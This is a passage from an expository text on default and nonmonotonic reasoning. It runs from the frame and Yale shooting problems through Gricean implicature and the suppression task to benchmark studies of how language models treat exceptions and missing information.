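Defaults also matter for questions about change. *The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two rules: after you paint an object, it has the new colour, and after you move it, it is in the new place. A red object is in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. What colour is it now? In classical logic the answer is "uncertain", because the rules leave open whether moving an object changes its colour.

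To get the expected answer, a translator could add that moving an object leaves its colour the same and painting it leaves its position the same. Such statements are called frame axioms. Most actions leave most things unchanged, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require almost 100,000 frame axioms. The frame problem is how to avoid writing them all. Frame axioms can also be false, since moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour.

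The obvious solution is to assume by default that everything stays as it was unless something changes it, which is known as the common sense law of inertia. This default suits some facts better than others. If Anna's record lists a fever on Monday and nobody records that it ended, a program with this default concludes that she still has a fever on Friday, and even a month later. The default is much more reliable for her blood group.

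### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that the inertia default can fail even in a very simple story. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. Hanks and McDermott, who were at Yale, described the story with four axioms:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. The gun is loaded after someone loads it.
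3. If someone shoots when the gun is loaded, the person is dead afterwards, and the shot is abnormal with respect to the person being alive.
4. If a fact is true before an event, it is true afterwards, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

With *T*(*f*, *s*) for "fact *f* is true in situation *s*" and *AB* for "abnormal", the last axiom is

$$\forall f, e, s\,\big(T(f,s) \land \neg AB(f,e,s) \rightarrow T(f, \text{Result}(e,s))\big)$$

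Circumscribing *AB* minimizes abnormal changes, but there must be at least one. If nothing abnormal happened before the shot, the gun would still be loaded and the person still alive at that point, so the third axiom would make the shot abnormal.

We get the intended story by starting at the beginning and assuming that each event is normal for as long as possible. Loading the gun does not kill the person, and waiting neither kills the person nor unloads the gun. The gun is therefore still loaded when someone shoots, and the person's death from the shot is the only abnormal change.

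We can also reason backward from the end, assuming that the shot is normal and the person therefore survives it. By the third axiom, a shot from a loaded gun would have been abnormal, so the gun was not loaded. Since it was loaded before the wait, it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is the only abnormal change in this version.

| Moment | Intended story | Unintended story |
|---|---|---|
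| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| Abnormal change | the shot ends the person's life | waiting unloads the gun |

Each story has one abnormal change, and neither change can be removed without adding another. Under circumscription, a conclusion follows only if it is true in both stories, so we can't conclude whether the person dies. Default logic has the same problem, with one extension for each story. Hanks and McDermott found this surprising because the theory contains only one default. That default conflicts with itself when applied at different times, whereas the Nixon diamond has two rules that visibly conflict.

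The unintended story depends on reading an "if" backwards, from "the shot was normal" to "the gun was not loaded". A logic program does not allow that step. In this version, 1, 2 and 3 are the moments after loading, waiting and shooting:

```
loaded(1).
alive(2).
loaded(2) :- loaded(1), not ab(loaded,wait).
ab(alive,shoot) :- loaded(2).
alive(3) :- alive(2), not ab(alive,shoot).
```

No rule can derive that waiting is abnormal, so the gun stays loaded. The shot is then abnormal, and the program does not derive that the person is alive afterwards. The program has no other stable model. If a witness reports that the person survived, and someone adds alive(3) as a fact, a reader would suspect that the gun was no longer loaded or that the shot missed. The program still derives that the gun was loaded, because none of its rules derives the gun's state from the person's survival.

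The main reply to Hanks and McDermott was to use the order of time. Yoav Shoham proposed assuming normality from the earliest event to the latest, so that abnormal changes happen as late as possible. This selects the intended story, because its abnormal change comes at the shot rather than during the wait. Vladimir Lifschitz built a similar preference into a new version of circumscription. Hanks and McDermott objected that the intended answer now depended on the preference for late changes, which a translator had to justify separately for each kind of problem. They also pointed out that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded.

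The preference for late changes works better for predictions than for explanations. If you park a car in the morning and find it gone in the evening, the preference implies that the car disappeared just before you came back. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg proposed a different solution, in which how a situation came about does not affect whether it is abnormal.

Logicians have disagreed about how much the example shows. In a 1998 exchange with Shanahan in *Research methodology*, Hayes doubted that it was a problem at all. Shanahan replied that the story should be kept separate from the difficulty, which arises only with certain approaches to the frame problem. Several workable solutions now exist, and *The Frame Problem* calls the technical problem more or less solved. A translator still has to choose one, because the English text doesn't specify where to put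 unexplained changes.

Classical planning languages such as PDDL, a standard format for giving planning problems to a solver, avoid the problem through their notation. Each action lists the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false, and everything else stays the same. The starting state lists only what is true, and the planner treats every unlisted fact as false. If a hospital robot has to deliver medicine and nobody has checked whether a door is locked, the starting state will not list a fact about the lock. The planner will then treat the door as unlocked if the predicate is "locked", but as locked if the predicate is "unlocked".

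### How language models read "birds fly"

Linguists call sentences such as "birds fly" generics. To formalize a generic correctly, a language model has to recognize that it allows exceptions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning, including the Nixon diamond and the penguin example. They wrote 20 versions of each pattern and matching versions with invented words, such as "zarpies live in the ocean". The models answered yes-or-no questions, typically of the form: can one reasonably infer from "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog" that David has a tail? Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored the answers against expert judgments from the literature, which do not always match how ordinary people reason.

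On the 15 patterns that experts consider uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 percent. Eighteen of the 28 models scored above 75 percent, while most of the others were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Results varied more on the Nixon diamond, where the Claude models scored above 80 percent but the GPT-4 models ranged from below chance to 100 percent.

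Asking the models to reason step by step often made them less accurate. Among the 18 models that scored above 75 percent, accuracy fell by an average of 11.1 percentage points. Three older models lost more than 30 points each and accounted for over half of the total decline, while four models improved. Kirkpatrick and Sterken inspected wrong answers and found that some models treated an exception as a counterexample to the generic, while others accepted only strict deduction even though the question asked for a reasonable inference.

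In another test, Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked whether "Chuck is cute" *deductively* follows from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". It does not, because Chuck could be an exception. They then replaced "Cats are cute" with "All cats are cute", from which the conclusion does follow. On average, the models answered "yes" for this pattern about 75 percent of the time, with or without "all".

Some models may simply tend to say yes, as Kirkpatrick and Sterken acknowledge, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Given that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety does not fly, the models correctly declined in 87 percent of cases to infer that Tweety flies. They could respect an exception stated in the premises, but mostly did not allow for unstated ones. A translator with the same habit would write "birds fly" as a strict rule, which any penguin would contradict. The study did not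 test translation, and all its models date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores do not describe current systems.

### Choosing a formal language that allows exceptions

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) argue that language models should translate problems into answer set programming because it can express defaults and exceptions directly. In their system, LLM+ASP, a language model writes a program from a description of the problem and a short guide to the notation. The solver Clingo runs the program and returns the output to the model, which either accepts the result or revises the program and tries again.

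Ishay and Lee compared this with a system that used SMT solvers, which work with classical formulas and have built-in support for things such as arithmetic. Five language models took part, without a guide to either notation. The average scores were:

| Task | Answer set programming | SMT |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, true in every model | 92.9% | 35.8% |
| Defaults, true in at least one model | 84.3% | 35.0% |
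| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 82.1% | 60.1% |
| Hard logic grid puzzles | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Harder logic grid puzzles | 56.2% | 72.2% |
| Unusual Sudoku puzzles | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Planning with disguised names | 53.2% | 60.6% |

Guessing would score 33.3 percent on the two tasks with defaults, and the SMT version did barely better. On the task that required a conclusion to be true in every model, it answered "unknown" for 94.5 percent of the problems, although this was correct for only a third of them. You would expect these answers from classical formulas without added assumptions. As in Anna's case, the solver had no basis for assuming that an unstated exception did not apply.

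The gap is partly due to how the benchmark defines a correct answer, which depends on whether a conclusion holds in every model or in at least one. An answer set solver can compute exactly that. Classical solvers can also handle exceptions if a translator adds the missing assumptions as extra formulas, as completion and circumscription do. The language models mostly did not add these formulas on their own, whereas answer set programming has the assumption built into its notation.

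The advantage also depended on the task. On problems with stated priorities between conflicting rules, the language models scored 84.7 percent without any solver, slightly above their score with answer set programming. SMT did better than answer set programming on most of the puzzles and the planning task. Ishay and Lee attribute this to the models probably having seen more SMT code in training. When they gave the models the short guide, answer set programming overtook SMT on the hard grid puzzles and the planning task and came within a point of it on the other two, though the models had no guide for SMT.

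Running the program and revising it mainly removed errors that stopped it from working. On the grid puzzles and Sudoku, revision reduced the number of final programs with syntax errors from 360 to 18, while the number that ran but produced a wrong solution rose from 117 to 127. Across all 1,000 problems, 5.1 percent of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong, as were 37.3 percent of those that DeepSeek V3 accepted. Ishay and Lee note that a wrong solution is more useful to the model than a program with no solution, because the model can check it against the problem description. But this check can miss a strict rule translated as a default, or the reverse, because both lead to the same solution when the problem contains no exception.

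## What people leave unsaid when they ask a question

A hidden assumption distorts an answer only if the asker does not share it. If a nurse takes an empty allergy field to mean that Anna has no allergy, the program with default negation reaches the same conclusion she would have. The conclusion may be wrong, but the formalization did not introduce the mistake. So to judge how much harm a formal assumption does, we need to know what people normally assume when they ask and answer questions.

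### An objection from timetables and guest lists

People often use the closed-world assumption too. A traveller who finds no 9:15 train in a timetable concludes that there isn't one. Someone who asks "Who came?" and hears "Ann and Bob" concludes that nobody else did. A prover given only the listed trains or the two names would return "uncertain" about any other train or guest, and most people would consider that a misunderstanding. If so, the assumption is part of what was said, and a translator who leaves it out changes the meaning.

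Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) explains how people draw such conclusions. Conversation is normally cooperative, so listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the exchange requires (the maxim of quantity) and to say nothing for which they lack adequate evidence (part of the maxim of quality). If Clara had also come, a speaker who knew this and answered "Ann and Bob" would have given too little information. The listener assumes that the speaker is cooperative and well informed, and so infers that Clara did not come.

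Someone who hears "Ann and Bob came" may conclude that nobody else did. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. It is not part of what the words mean, since the sentence is still true if Clara came as well. The speaker can also cancel it, for instance by adding "and maybe some others".

An omission sometimes implies that the speaker lacks information, rather than that something is false. In one of Grice's examples, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". This is too vague to be useful, so the listener concludes that the speaker does not know which town it is. In another example, a teacher writes a reference for a former pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and mentions only good English and regular attendance. The teacher must know how good the pupil is at philosophy, so the reader concludes that the pupil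 is bad at it. The conclusions differ because only the teacher was in a position to say more.

An empty allergy field could be like either example or neither. Grice's reasoning applies only when a speaker chose what to leave out, and perhaps no one chose to leave the field empty.

### Exhaustive answers as circumscription

When a listener takes the answer "Ann and Bob" as a complete list, linguists call this the exhaustive interpretation of the answer. *Pragmatic Meaning and Non-monotonic Reasoning* (Schulz and van Rooij, 2005) starts from a definition that Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof proposed in 1984. That definition is almost the same as McCarthy's circumscription, with the question's predicate minimized.

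Let [*A*] be the set of situations in which the answer *A* is true, and let *P* be the predicate in the question, here "came". Write *v* <<sub>*P*</sub> *w* if the two situations differ only in *P*, and *P* is true of only some, or none, of the things in *v* that it is true of in *w*. The exhaustive interpretation keeps the situations that have no smaller rival:

$$\text{exh}(A,P) = \{\, w \in [A] : \text{there is no } v \in [A] \text{ such that } v <_P w \,\}$$

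If the only possible guests are Ann, Bob and Clara, the answer "Ann and Bob" is true in two situations, one with Clara and one without her. Only the situation without her is kept, because it has fewer guests.

The same definition turns some conditionals into "if and only if". When someone asks "Will Mary win?" and hears "Yes, if John doesn't realize that she is bluffing", people tend to infer that she will lose if John does realize. Completion strengthens a rule in the same way, so people sometimes make that assumption too.

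But people do not read every answer this way. Here are four of Schulz and van Rooij's examples alongside the result of entering each answer in a logic program and treating everything else as false:

| Question and answer | What a listener concludes | What the program concludes |
|---|---|---|
| "Who passed the examination?" "John and Mary." | nobody else passed | nobody else passed |
| "Who has a light?" "John." | nothing about anyone else | nobody else has a light |
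| "What cards did you have?" (in poker) "Two aces." | no other cards that would improve the hand | no other cards at all |
| "Who passed the examination?" "Not John." | the speaker knows nothing more | nobody passed |

Someone who asks who has a light needs only one name, so the answer does not have to be complete. A poker player who asks what cards someone held wants to know how good the hand was, so the answer can leave out a seven or a nine. According to Schulz and van Rooij, the interpretation of an answer depends on the information that the questioner is known to want.

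The same question and answer can support different conclusions, depending on what the asker wants to know. Mr. Smith asks an employee, "Who was at yesterday's meeting?" and hears "John and Mary". If he wants to know which of his employees attended, he can conclude that no other employee did. If both know that he is worried about rivals from other companies, he can conclude that no other rival was there. Groenendijk and Stokhof's definition cannot produce this difference, because it depends only on the meanings of the question's predicate and the answer. A translator who works from the two sentences alone cannot capture it either.

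Schulz and van Rooij also explain why "not mentioned" sometimes means "false" and sometimes only "not known". They divide the inference into two steps, an approach they had developed in *Exhaustive interpretation of complex sentences*. Suppose Bob answers "Mary" when asked who passed. The listener first uses the maxims to rule out that Bob knows Peter passed, because he would then have mentioned Peter. Bob may still know that Peter failed, or not know either way. To conclude that Peter failed, the listener must also assume that Bob is as well informed as his answer allows.

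Listeners usually make this second assumption, since there is little point in asking someone who doesn't know. But if Bob says "As far as I know, Mary", they drop it and conclude only that he has no information that Peter passed. The second step applies Moore's premise about the older brother to someone else by assuming that if Peter had passed, Bob would know. A program that uses the closed-world assumption always takes both steps.

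The evidence for these readings is mainly linguists' judgments about short invented dialogues. It shows that people distinguish between kinds of questions, but it doesn't show how often a nurse would read an empty field as "no allergy".

### Byrne's suppression task

Experiments have measured how readily people withdraw a conclusion when a new condition comes up. In the best-known one, Byrne (1989, *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*) divided college students into three groups. The first group read that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she does have an essay to write. Almost everyone in this group accepted that she will study late there.

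The other two groups read the same sentences plus a second conditional. For one group, this was an alternative condition (another reason to study in the library, such as having a textbook to read), and nearly everyone still accepted the conclusion. The other group read an additional condition, that she will study late in the library if it stays open. Only 38 percent of this group accepted the conclusion, a drop psychologists call the suppression effect.

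In classical logic the conclusion still follows in all three cases. The second conditional reminded the students that the library might be closed, but nobody told them that it was.

Later studies found the same pattern. Cariani and Rips combined the results of several in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*. Typically, about half of participants accepted the conclusion when there was an additional condition. With an alternative condition, nearly as many accepted it as with no second conditional. The effect also appeared in Cariani and Rips's own experiments, in which they told students to accept a conclusion only if it must be true whenever the premises are.

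The two added conditionals have the same grammatical form, so the form cannot explain the difference. Readers know that nobody can study in a closed library, but that a student with an essay to write doesn't also need a textbook to read as a reason to study there.

Alternative conditions affect a different inference. When told that the woman has no essay to write, some people conclude that she will not study late in the library. This is a fallacy in classical logic, but it follows from the completion of the rule. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) shows that completion also predicts when people stop drawing this conclusion. With one rule, she studies late if and only if she has an essay. With the alternative added, she does so if and only if she has an essay or a textbook, so she might still study late without an essay. Byrne's participants were less willing to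 draw the conclusion in this case, although Cariani and Rips warn that there is much less data on such inferences.

### The library as a logic program

Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen took these results as evidence that people reason somewhat like a logic program. Their paper *Semantic Interpretation as Computation in Nonmonotonic Logic* (2005) describes a listener who uses a form of closed-world reasoning to find an interpretation in which everything the speaker said is true. The listener first uses general knowledge to work out what the sentences mean, then draws conclusions from that interpretation.

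In this model, "if she has an essay, she will study late in the library" becomes a rule with an exception: she will study there if she has an essay and nothing abnormal prevents it. If the text mentions no obstacle, the listener assumes that there is none and accepts the conclusion. The additional condition suggests a possible obstacle, so the listener adds a rule that a closed library counts as abnormal. In program form, the interpretation looks like this:

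```
library :- essay, not ab1.
library :- open, not ab2.
ab1 :- not open.
ab2 :- not essay.
essay.
```

Here "ab1" and "ab2" stand for obstacles to the first and second rules. The program contains no information about whether the library is open. An ordinary solver therefore treats "open" as false and derives "ab1", which blocks the first rule. The second rule fails too, so the solver's answer is that she will not study late in the library.

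Stenning and van Lambalgen avoid this answer by using three truth values and applying the closed-world assumption only in part. They treat an obstacle as false if the listener knows of nothing that could cause it, but they leave "open" unknown. The truth value of ab1 is then also unknown, and so is whether she will study in the library. This fits the students who declined to conclude that she will study there, which is different from concluding that she won't.

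| Formalization of the same sentences | Will she study late in the library? |
|---|---|
| Two strict conditionals in classical logic | yes |
| Two plain rules in a logic program | yes |
| Rules with obstacles, everything unstated false | no |
| Rules with obstacles, "open" left unknown | unknown |

The first two rows show that a word-for-word translation misses the effect in both classical logic and a logic program. The last two rows use the same rules and differ only in how they treat one missing fact.

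Steffen Hölldobler and Carroline Kencana Ramli accept the general approach, but in 2009 they showed that some of the technical claims were wrong and that the three-valued logic Stenning and van Lambalgen had chosen was inadequate for the task. The model works with a different three-valued logic, which Jan Łukasiewicz had devised.

Cariani and Rips question whether the results call for a nonmonotonic logic. In their account, a conditional is true if its then-part is true in every situation under consideration where its if-part is true. At first, readers consider only typical situations, in which the library is open. The second conditional leads them to consider situations in which it is closed. In one of these, the woman might have an essay to write but not study in the library, so readers no longer accept the first conditional. Because that conditional is a premise of the inference, they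 can doubt the conclusion without rejecting a valid inference.

The two accounts disagree about where to put the assumption that the library is open. Stenning and van Lambalgen treat it as a default in the reader's logic, while Cariani and Rips treat it as part of the context in which the reader understands the first sentence. In both accounts, readers made the assumption without being told to and dropped it when someone mentioned opening hours. A translator has to notice the assumption whichever account is right, and the logic won't help, because the rule that a closed library is an obstacle comes from knowledge about libraries. Stenning and van Lambalgen consider such interpretation fast and automatic, which may be why someone formalizing by hand can easily overlook the assumption.

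### Closing the world for some predicates only

The objection is therefore right about timetables and guest lists. Both sides took for granted that these were complete, and translating them into classical formulas without a completeness assumption would lose that information. But the objection does not justify a program that treats every missing fact as false.

Suppose a clinic uses a standard logic program that contains today's staff rota, the patients' allergies and a note that Dr Lee has a phone charger. A receptionist asks whether Dr Patel is working today, whether Anna is allergic to penicillin, and whether anyone besides Dr Lee has a charger. The program has no record of any of these things, so it answers no to all three questions. The receptionist would have drawn the first conclusion from the rota. Whether the second is justified depends on whether anyone asked Anna about her allergies.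 Hardly anyone would draw the third, because the note about Dr Lee's charger was never meant to list every charger.

If a colleague mentions that the clinic lost some allergy entries when it changed software, the receptionist will probably stop relying on the empty field, much as Byrne's students stopped relying on the library being open. Even if someone added the remark to the program as a fact, the program would still answer that Anna has no allergy unless a rule connected lost entries with allergies. To write such a rule, a translator has to know which records people trust and what would make them lose that trust.

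A listener applies Grice's maxims to the program's answer as well. When a colleague says "Anna is not allergic", a nurse assumes the colleague has adequate evidence, such as a test or a conversation with Anna. The nurse is likely to assume the same when the sentence comes from a computer, even if the program based it only on an empty field.

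## How language models treat missing information

In most current systems, a language model translates the question into logic and has to judge which records are complete. The model may instead skip the solver and answer the question itself. Either way, it has to treat each missing fact as false or as unknown. In 2026 several research groups tested how models do this, mostly by asking for answers in words. Their results therefore show how models interpret missing information rather than what they would write in a program.

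Older benchmarks often could not show this because they applied one convention throughout. *LAMBADA* (2022) explains that ProofWriter, a widely used set of synthetic puzzles, has an open-world part and a closed-world part. "Unknown" can be correct only in the open-world part, so a model that answers "unknown" whenever it finds no proof could do well there and badly on the closed-world part.

### A dataset with two meanings of "not"

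The dataset PARARULE-Plus has a stranger convention. According to Mensfelt and colleagues, who used it to test their Prolog server, "not" has two meanings within a single puzzle. Each puzzle consists of short facts such as "Anne is rough", some rules, and a statement to judge true or false. In a rule, "not rough" applies to Anne if the opening facts do not include "Anne is rough", even if another rule implies it. In the final question, "Anne is not rough" is true only if the puzzle neither states nor implies that she is rough.

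One puzzle asks whether Charlie is smart. Its rules include "if someone is not dull then they are kind" and "if someone is kind then they are smart". The opening facts do not include Charlie being dull, so Charlie counts as not dull, and is therefore kind and smart. The dataset's answer is "true". But other rules in the same puzzle imply that Charlie is dull, which contradicts the assumption behind that answer. If the question had been whether Charlie is not dull, the answer would have been "false".

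OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini got this puzzle wrong. It derived that Charlie is dull, concluded that the rule about people who are not dull did not apply, and answered "false". Most readers would probably do the same. However, the prompt included explanations and examples of both meanings.

The model that translated the puzzles into Prolog also received the convention in its prompt, as a procedure. It had to record every opening fact a second time under the predicate "initially", and then use that predicate for every "not" in a rule:

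```
kind(X) :- \+ initially(dull, X).
smart(X) :- kind(X).
```

The sign "\+" is Prolog's default negation. Because the program has no record of initially(dull, charlie), the solver concludes that Charlie is kind, whatever the other rules imply. The Prolog pipelines were almost perfect on the 200 puzzles chosen because this convention matters in them. This is good evidence that a model can build a stated convention into a program, but not that it would discover the convention on its own, and the puzzle's sentences contain no clue to it.

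*Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language* (Bao, Peng and colleagues, 2022) introduces the PARARULE-Plus dataset and lists it as using negation as failure. That description fits the final questions but not the rules, so a translator who relied on it could easily make mistakes.

The resulting mistake would be hard to detect from the scores. In the general sample of 400 puzzles, Mensfelt and colleagues found that ordinary Prolog negation gives a different answer in only 6 and runs forever in 15. A translator who used it everywhere and made no other errors would still get 379 puzzles right, or almost 95 percent. The other 21 puzzles account for nearly all the stronger models' mistakes, including all five errors that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made without extended reasoning and the only error o4-mini made.

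PARARULE-Plus has another weakness. According to *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (2025), every question whose answer is "true" originally had the form "A is B", and every question whose answer is "false" had the form "A is not B". A model trained on the dataset could learn to answer by checking only whether the question contains "not". GPT-4.1 did not use this shortcut, since it scored only 76 percent without a solver. But high scores from models trained on PARARULE-Plus may be weak evidence of how they treat missing facts.

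### Four readings of the same rules

Bao and colleagues built a benchmark, NAF-Bench, to test how "not" is read. They generated 120 programs, each with one question, and used solvers to compute the answer under four readings: Prolog's search, the well-founded semantics, truth in at least one stable model, and truth in every stable model. Thirty programs have no loop through negation, so all four readings agree. The other 90 have loops like those of the two nurses or the party guests, and the readings disagree.

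They then turned each rule into an English sentence. Each model answered the question about a program five times, in separate conversations. Four of the prompts named a reading, and one did not. These are the percentages of correct answers when the prompt named the reading:

| Model | In some stable model | In every stable model | Well-founded | Prolog's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
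| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |
| Llama3-8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |

Bao and colleagues classify the top three as frontier models. The other three are small open models, which anyone can download and run.

In most of its errors, o4-mini correctly identified the statements in a loop as undefined under the well-founded semantics, but then treated whatever depended on them as false, even though the prompt specified three truth values. In the example of the two nurses, this would be like labeling "the day nurse is covering the ward" as undefined and then concluding that the ward is not covered.

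The small models had trouble mainly with loops. Llama3-8B scored 78 percent on programs without loops and between 30 and 51 percent on programs with them. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 81 percent to between 35 and 52 percent. Qwen2.5-coder was the exception, scoring between 62 and 72 percent with or without loops. Longer programs were no harder than short ones.

Some correct answers were accidental. Thirty of the programs have no stable model, so the correct answer to whether a statement is true in every stable model is "yes", because there is no model in which it could be false. Qwen2.5-coder gave that answer 23 times and Llama3-8B 25 times. Only one of Qwen's explanations mentioned that there was no stable model, and none of Llama's did. Both had apparently followed the rules forward as if the loop were not there. When the question was whether the statement is true in *some* stable model, which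 makes the correct answer "no", Qwen was right on 3 of the same 30 programs and Llama on 2.

The order of the sentences also affected the small models, although it does not change the correct answers here. Bao and colleagues presented the rules of each program in four different orders. The small models changed their answer at least once in 54 to 67 percent of cases, o4-mini in 15 percent, and the two strongest models in at most 1 percent.

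The small models may be more capable than their scores suggest. DeepSeek-R1 often worked out that a statement was undefined but then failed to select "cannot be determined", or expressed the result in a way the scoring program missed. Newer open models also do better. On a separate public set of 77 programs, Gemma4-31B scored 100 percent for Prolog's search and 99 percent for the well-founded semantics, but only 86 and 78 percent for the two readings based on stable models.

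### What models assume when nobody names a reading

People rarely specify a semantics when they ask a question, so the prompt that named no reading is closer to ordinary use. It asked only for commonsense reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer as each other on all 120 programs, and their answers do not match any of the four readings. The questions in this table are everyday versions of the four kinds of program:

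| Kind of program | Prolog's search | Well-founded | Some stable model | Every stable model | The two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Is the day nurse covering the ward?" | no answer | undefined | yes | no | cannot be determined |
| "Is the ward covered?" | no answer | undefined | yes | yes | yes |
| "Is Alice going to the party?" | no answer | undefined | no | yes | cannot be determined |

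The two models answered as if they had looked for consistent ways to resolve each loop. If there was at least one, and the statement was true in all of them, they answered "yes". If the resolutions disagreed, or there were none, they declined to answer. A sensible person would probably do the same. This approach avoids the empty "yes" about Alice and allows the reasoning by cases that the well-founded semantics leaves out.

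However, models may reach the same answer through different reasoning. In one recorded explanation, Claude Sonnet 5 tried both ways of resolving a loop and found that the conclusion held in each. In an explanation for the same kind of program, GPT-5.6 Sol simply assumed one statement in the loop was false and continued from there.

Because of this default, either model will probably answer "yes" if asked directly whether the ward is covered. But if the same model translates the rules word for word, neither Prolog nor a solver for the well-founded semantics will return that answer. The translation would then depart from the model's own reading of the rules, which seems closer to what the asker meant.

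On the programs with loops, o4-mini gave the same answer as the two strongest models in 86 of 90 cases. The small models had no consistent default and gave mixed answers even to programs of the same kind. On the 30 programs without loops, where every reading gives "yes", several models were too cautious: o4-mini answered "cannot be determined" 18 times, Qwen2.5-coder 20 times and DeepSeek-R1 22 times.

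### When the prompt declares which records are complete

Missing records are more common in ordinary questions than loops through negation. Belardinelli and colleagues tested whether models follow an explicit instruction about how to treat them. Each of their 320 scenarios, such as the one about putting Service F into production, appears in three versions, for a total of 960 items. The three versions have the same facts, rules and question, but the instruction specifies either an open world, a closed world, or a local closed world with a list of complete predicates.

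In 128 scenarios, the instruction does not affect the correct answer, because the record either settles the answer or contains an explicit denial. In the other 192, changing the instruction changes the correct answer from "unknown" to "false". Under the instruction with a list, the correct answer is "false" in half of these 192 and "unknown" in the other half.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure. A program that ignored the instruction and always treated missing facts as unknown would get all 384 items from the unaffected scenarios right, as well as 288 of the remaining 576. It would score 70 percent without ever adjusting to the instruction. For this reason Belardinelli and colleagues also counted how many of the 192 scenarios a model got right in all three versions. The last two columns show accuracy on the versions with a list, first where the predicate in question is on the list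 and then where it is not:

| Model | Overall | All three versions right | Listed, so "false" | Not listed, so "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
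| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

Llama 4 Scout scores barely better overall than a program that ignores the instruction. Mistral Medium 3.5 has an excellent overall score, but in about 41 of its roughly 42 errors per run, it answered "unknown" even though the prompt declared the predicate complete and the record did not support the statement. For example, in the version of the Service F scenario with a list, "may deploy" is on the list, so the correct answer is "false". The typical wrong answer is "unknown", apparently because the record contains nothing about approval.

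The prompts stated explicitly that a missing fact is false if its predicate is complete, and that this "does not require an explicit negative fact". Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect scores also make it unlikely that the items were unclear or marked with wrong answers.

Belardinelli and colleagues then changed the declaration during a conversation. In each of 100 dialogues, no predicate was complete at first, then all were, and finally only some were. Every model handled the change to a completely closed world almost perfectly. Several models erred when the list was then shortened but still included the predicate in question, so that the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97 percent of these cases, Mistral Small in 79 percent, Mistral Medium in 33 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4 percent. Llama 4 Maverick never did. Treating all missing facts alike seems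 to be easier for the models than checking which predicates the declaration covers.

Some of the scores also depend on how much randomness is allowed in a model's output. The main results come from the setting that makes output as repeatable as possible. When Belardinelli and colleagues allowed more randomness, DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall accuracy fell by only 3 points, but the share of scenarios it got right in all three versions fell from 77 to 61 percent.

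All the scenarios come from templates with simple, repetitive sentences. They test whether a model follows an explicit rule about missing facts, which is easier than judging for itself whether a real record is complete.

### When completeness is only implied

Real documents seldom state which predicates are complete, so a reader has to infer from a heading or a description whether a list covers the question. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in *When Absence Is Evidence* with 2,500 pairs of items. Both items in a pair have the same question and the same facts, which do not support a "yes". One item describes the source as complete for the question, so the correct answer is "no". In the other, the source does not fully cover the question, so the correct answer is "unknown".

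For example, the question in two items is whether a fictional conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both items list the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings in one item and from the "highlights digest" in the other. A master index should include every paper, whereas a digest of highlights leaves most of them out.

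With a plain prompt that did not explain when a "no" is justified, all three models tested were too ready to answer "no":

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "no" when "unknown" was correct | 37.2% | 40.8% | 76.0% |
| Answered "unknown" when "no" was correct | 21.6% | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| Got both items in a pair right | 42.8% | 47.6% | 23.2% |

The models did better when a list was complete but too narrow for the question than when it was partial. An index of main-track papers, for example, is too narrow for a question about all tracks. The models got both items right in 44 to 69 percent of pairs with a narrow list and in 2 to 28 percent of pairs with a partial one.

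Adding the rule to the prompt helped only when the text stated whether the list was complete. With the rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 98 percent of the pairs with partial lists right when completeness was stated, but 11 percent when it was only implied, as in "highlights digest". Qwen3.5-9B scored 59 and 10 percent, and Gemma-4-12B scored 50 percent and zero. When completeness was implied, the models usually recognized that a master index is complete, but Haiku treated a partial source as complete in 72 percent of cases, Qwen in 80 percent and Gemma in all of them.

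A translator with the same habit would apply the closed-world assumption to a digest, treating anything the digest leaves out as false. Every resulting negative answer would follow validly from the false premise that the digest is complete.

Min and colleagues determined the correct answers from how they generated the items, and checked only a sample by hand. They did not ask people the same questions. Some readers might also take "the update bulletin lists these paper titles" to mean a full list, since people often assume that a list given in answer to a question is complete. It is therefore uncertain how much worse the models are than people.

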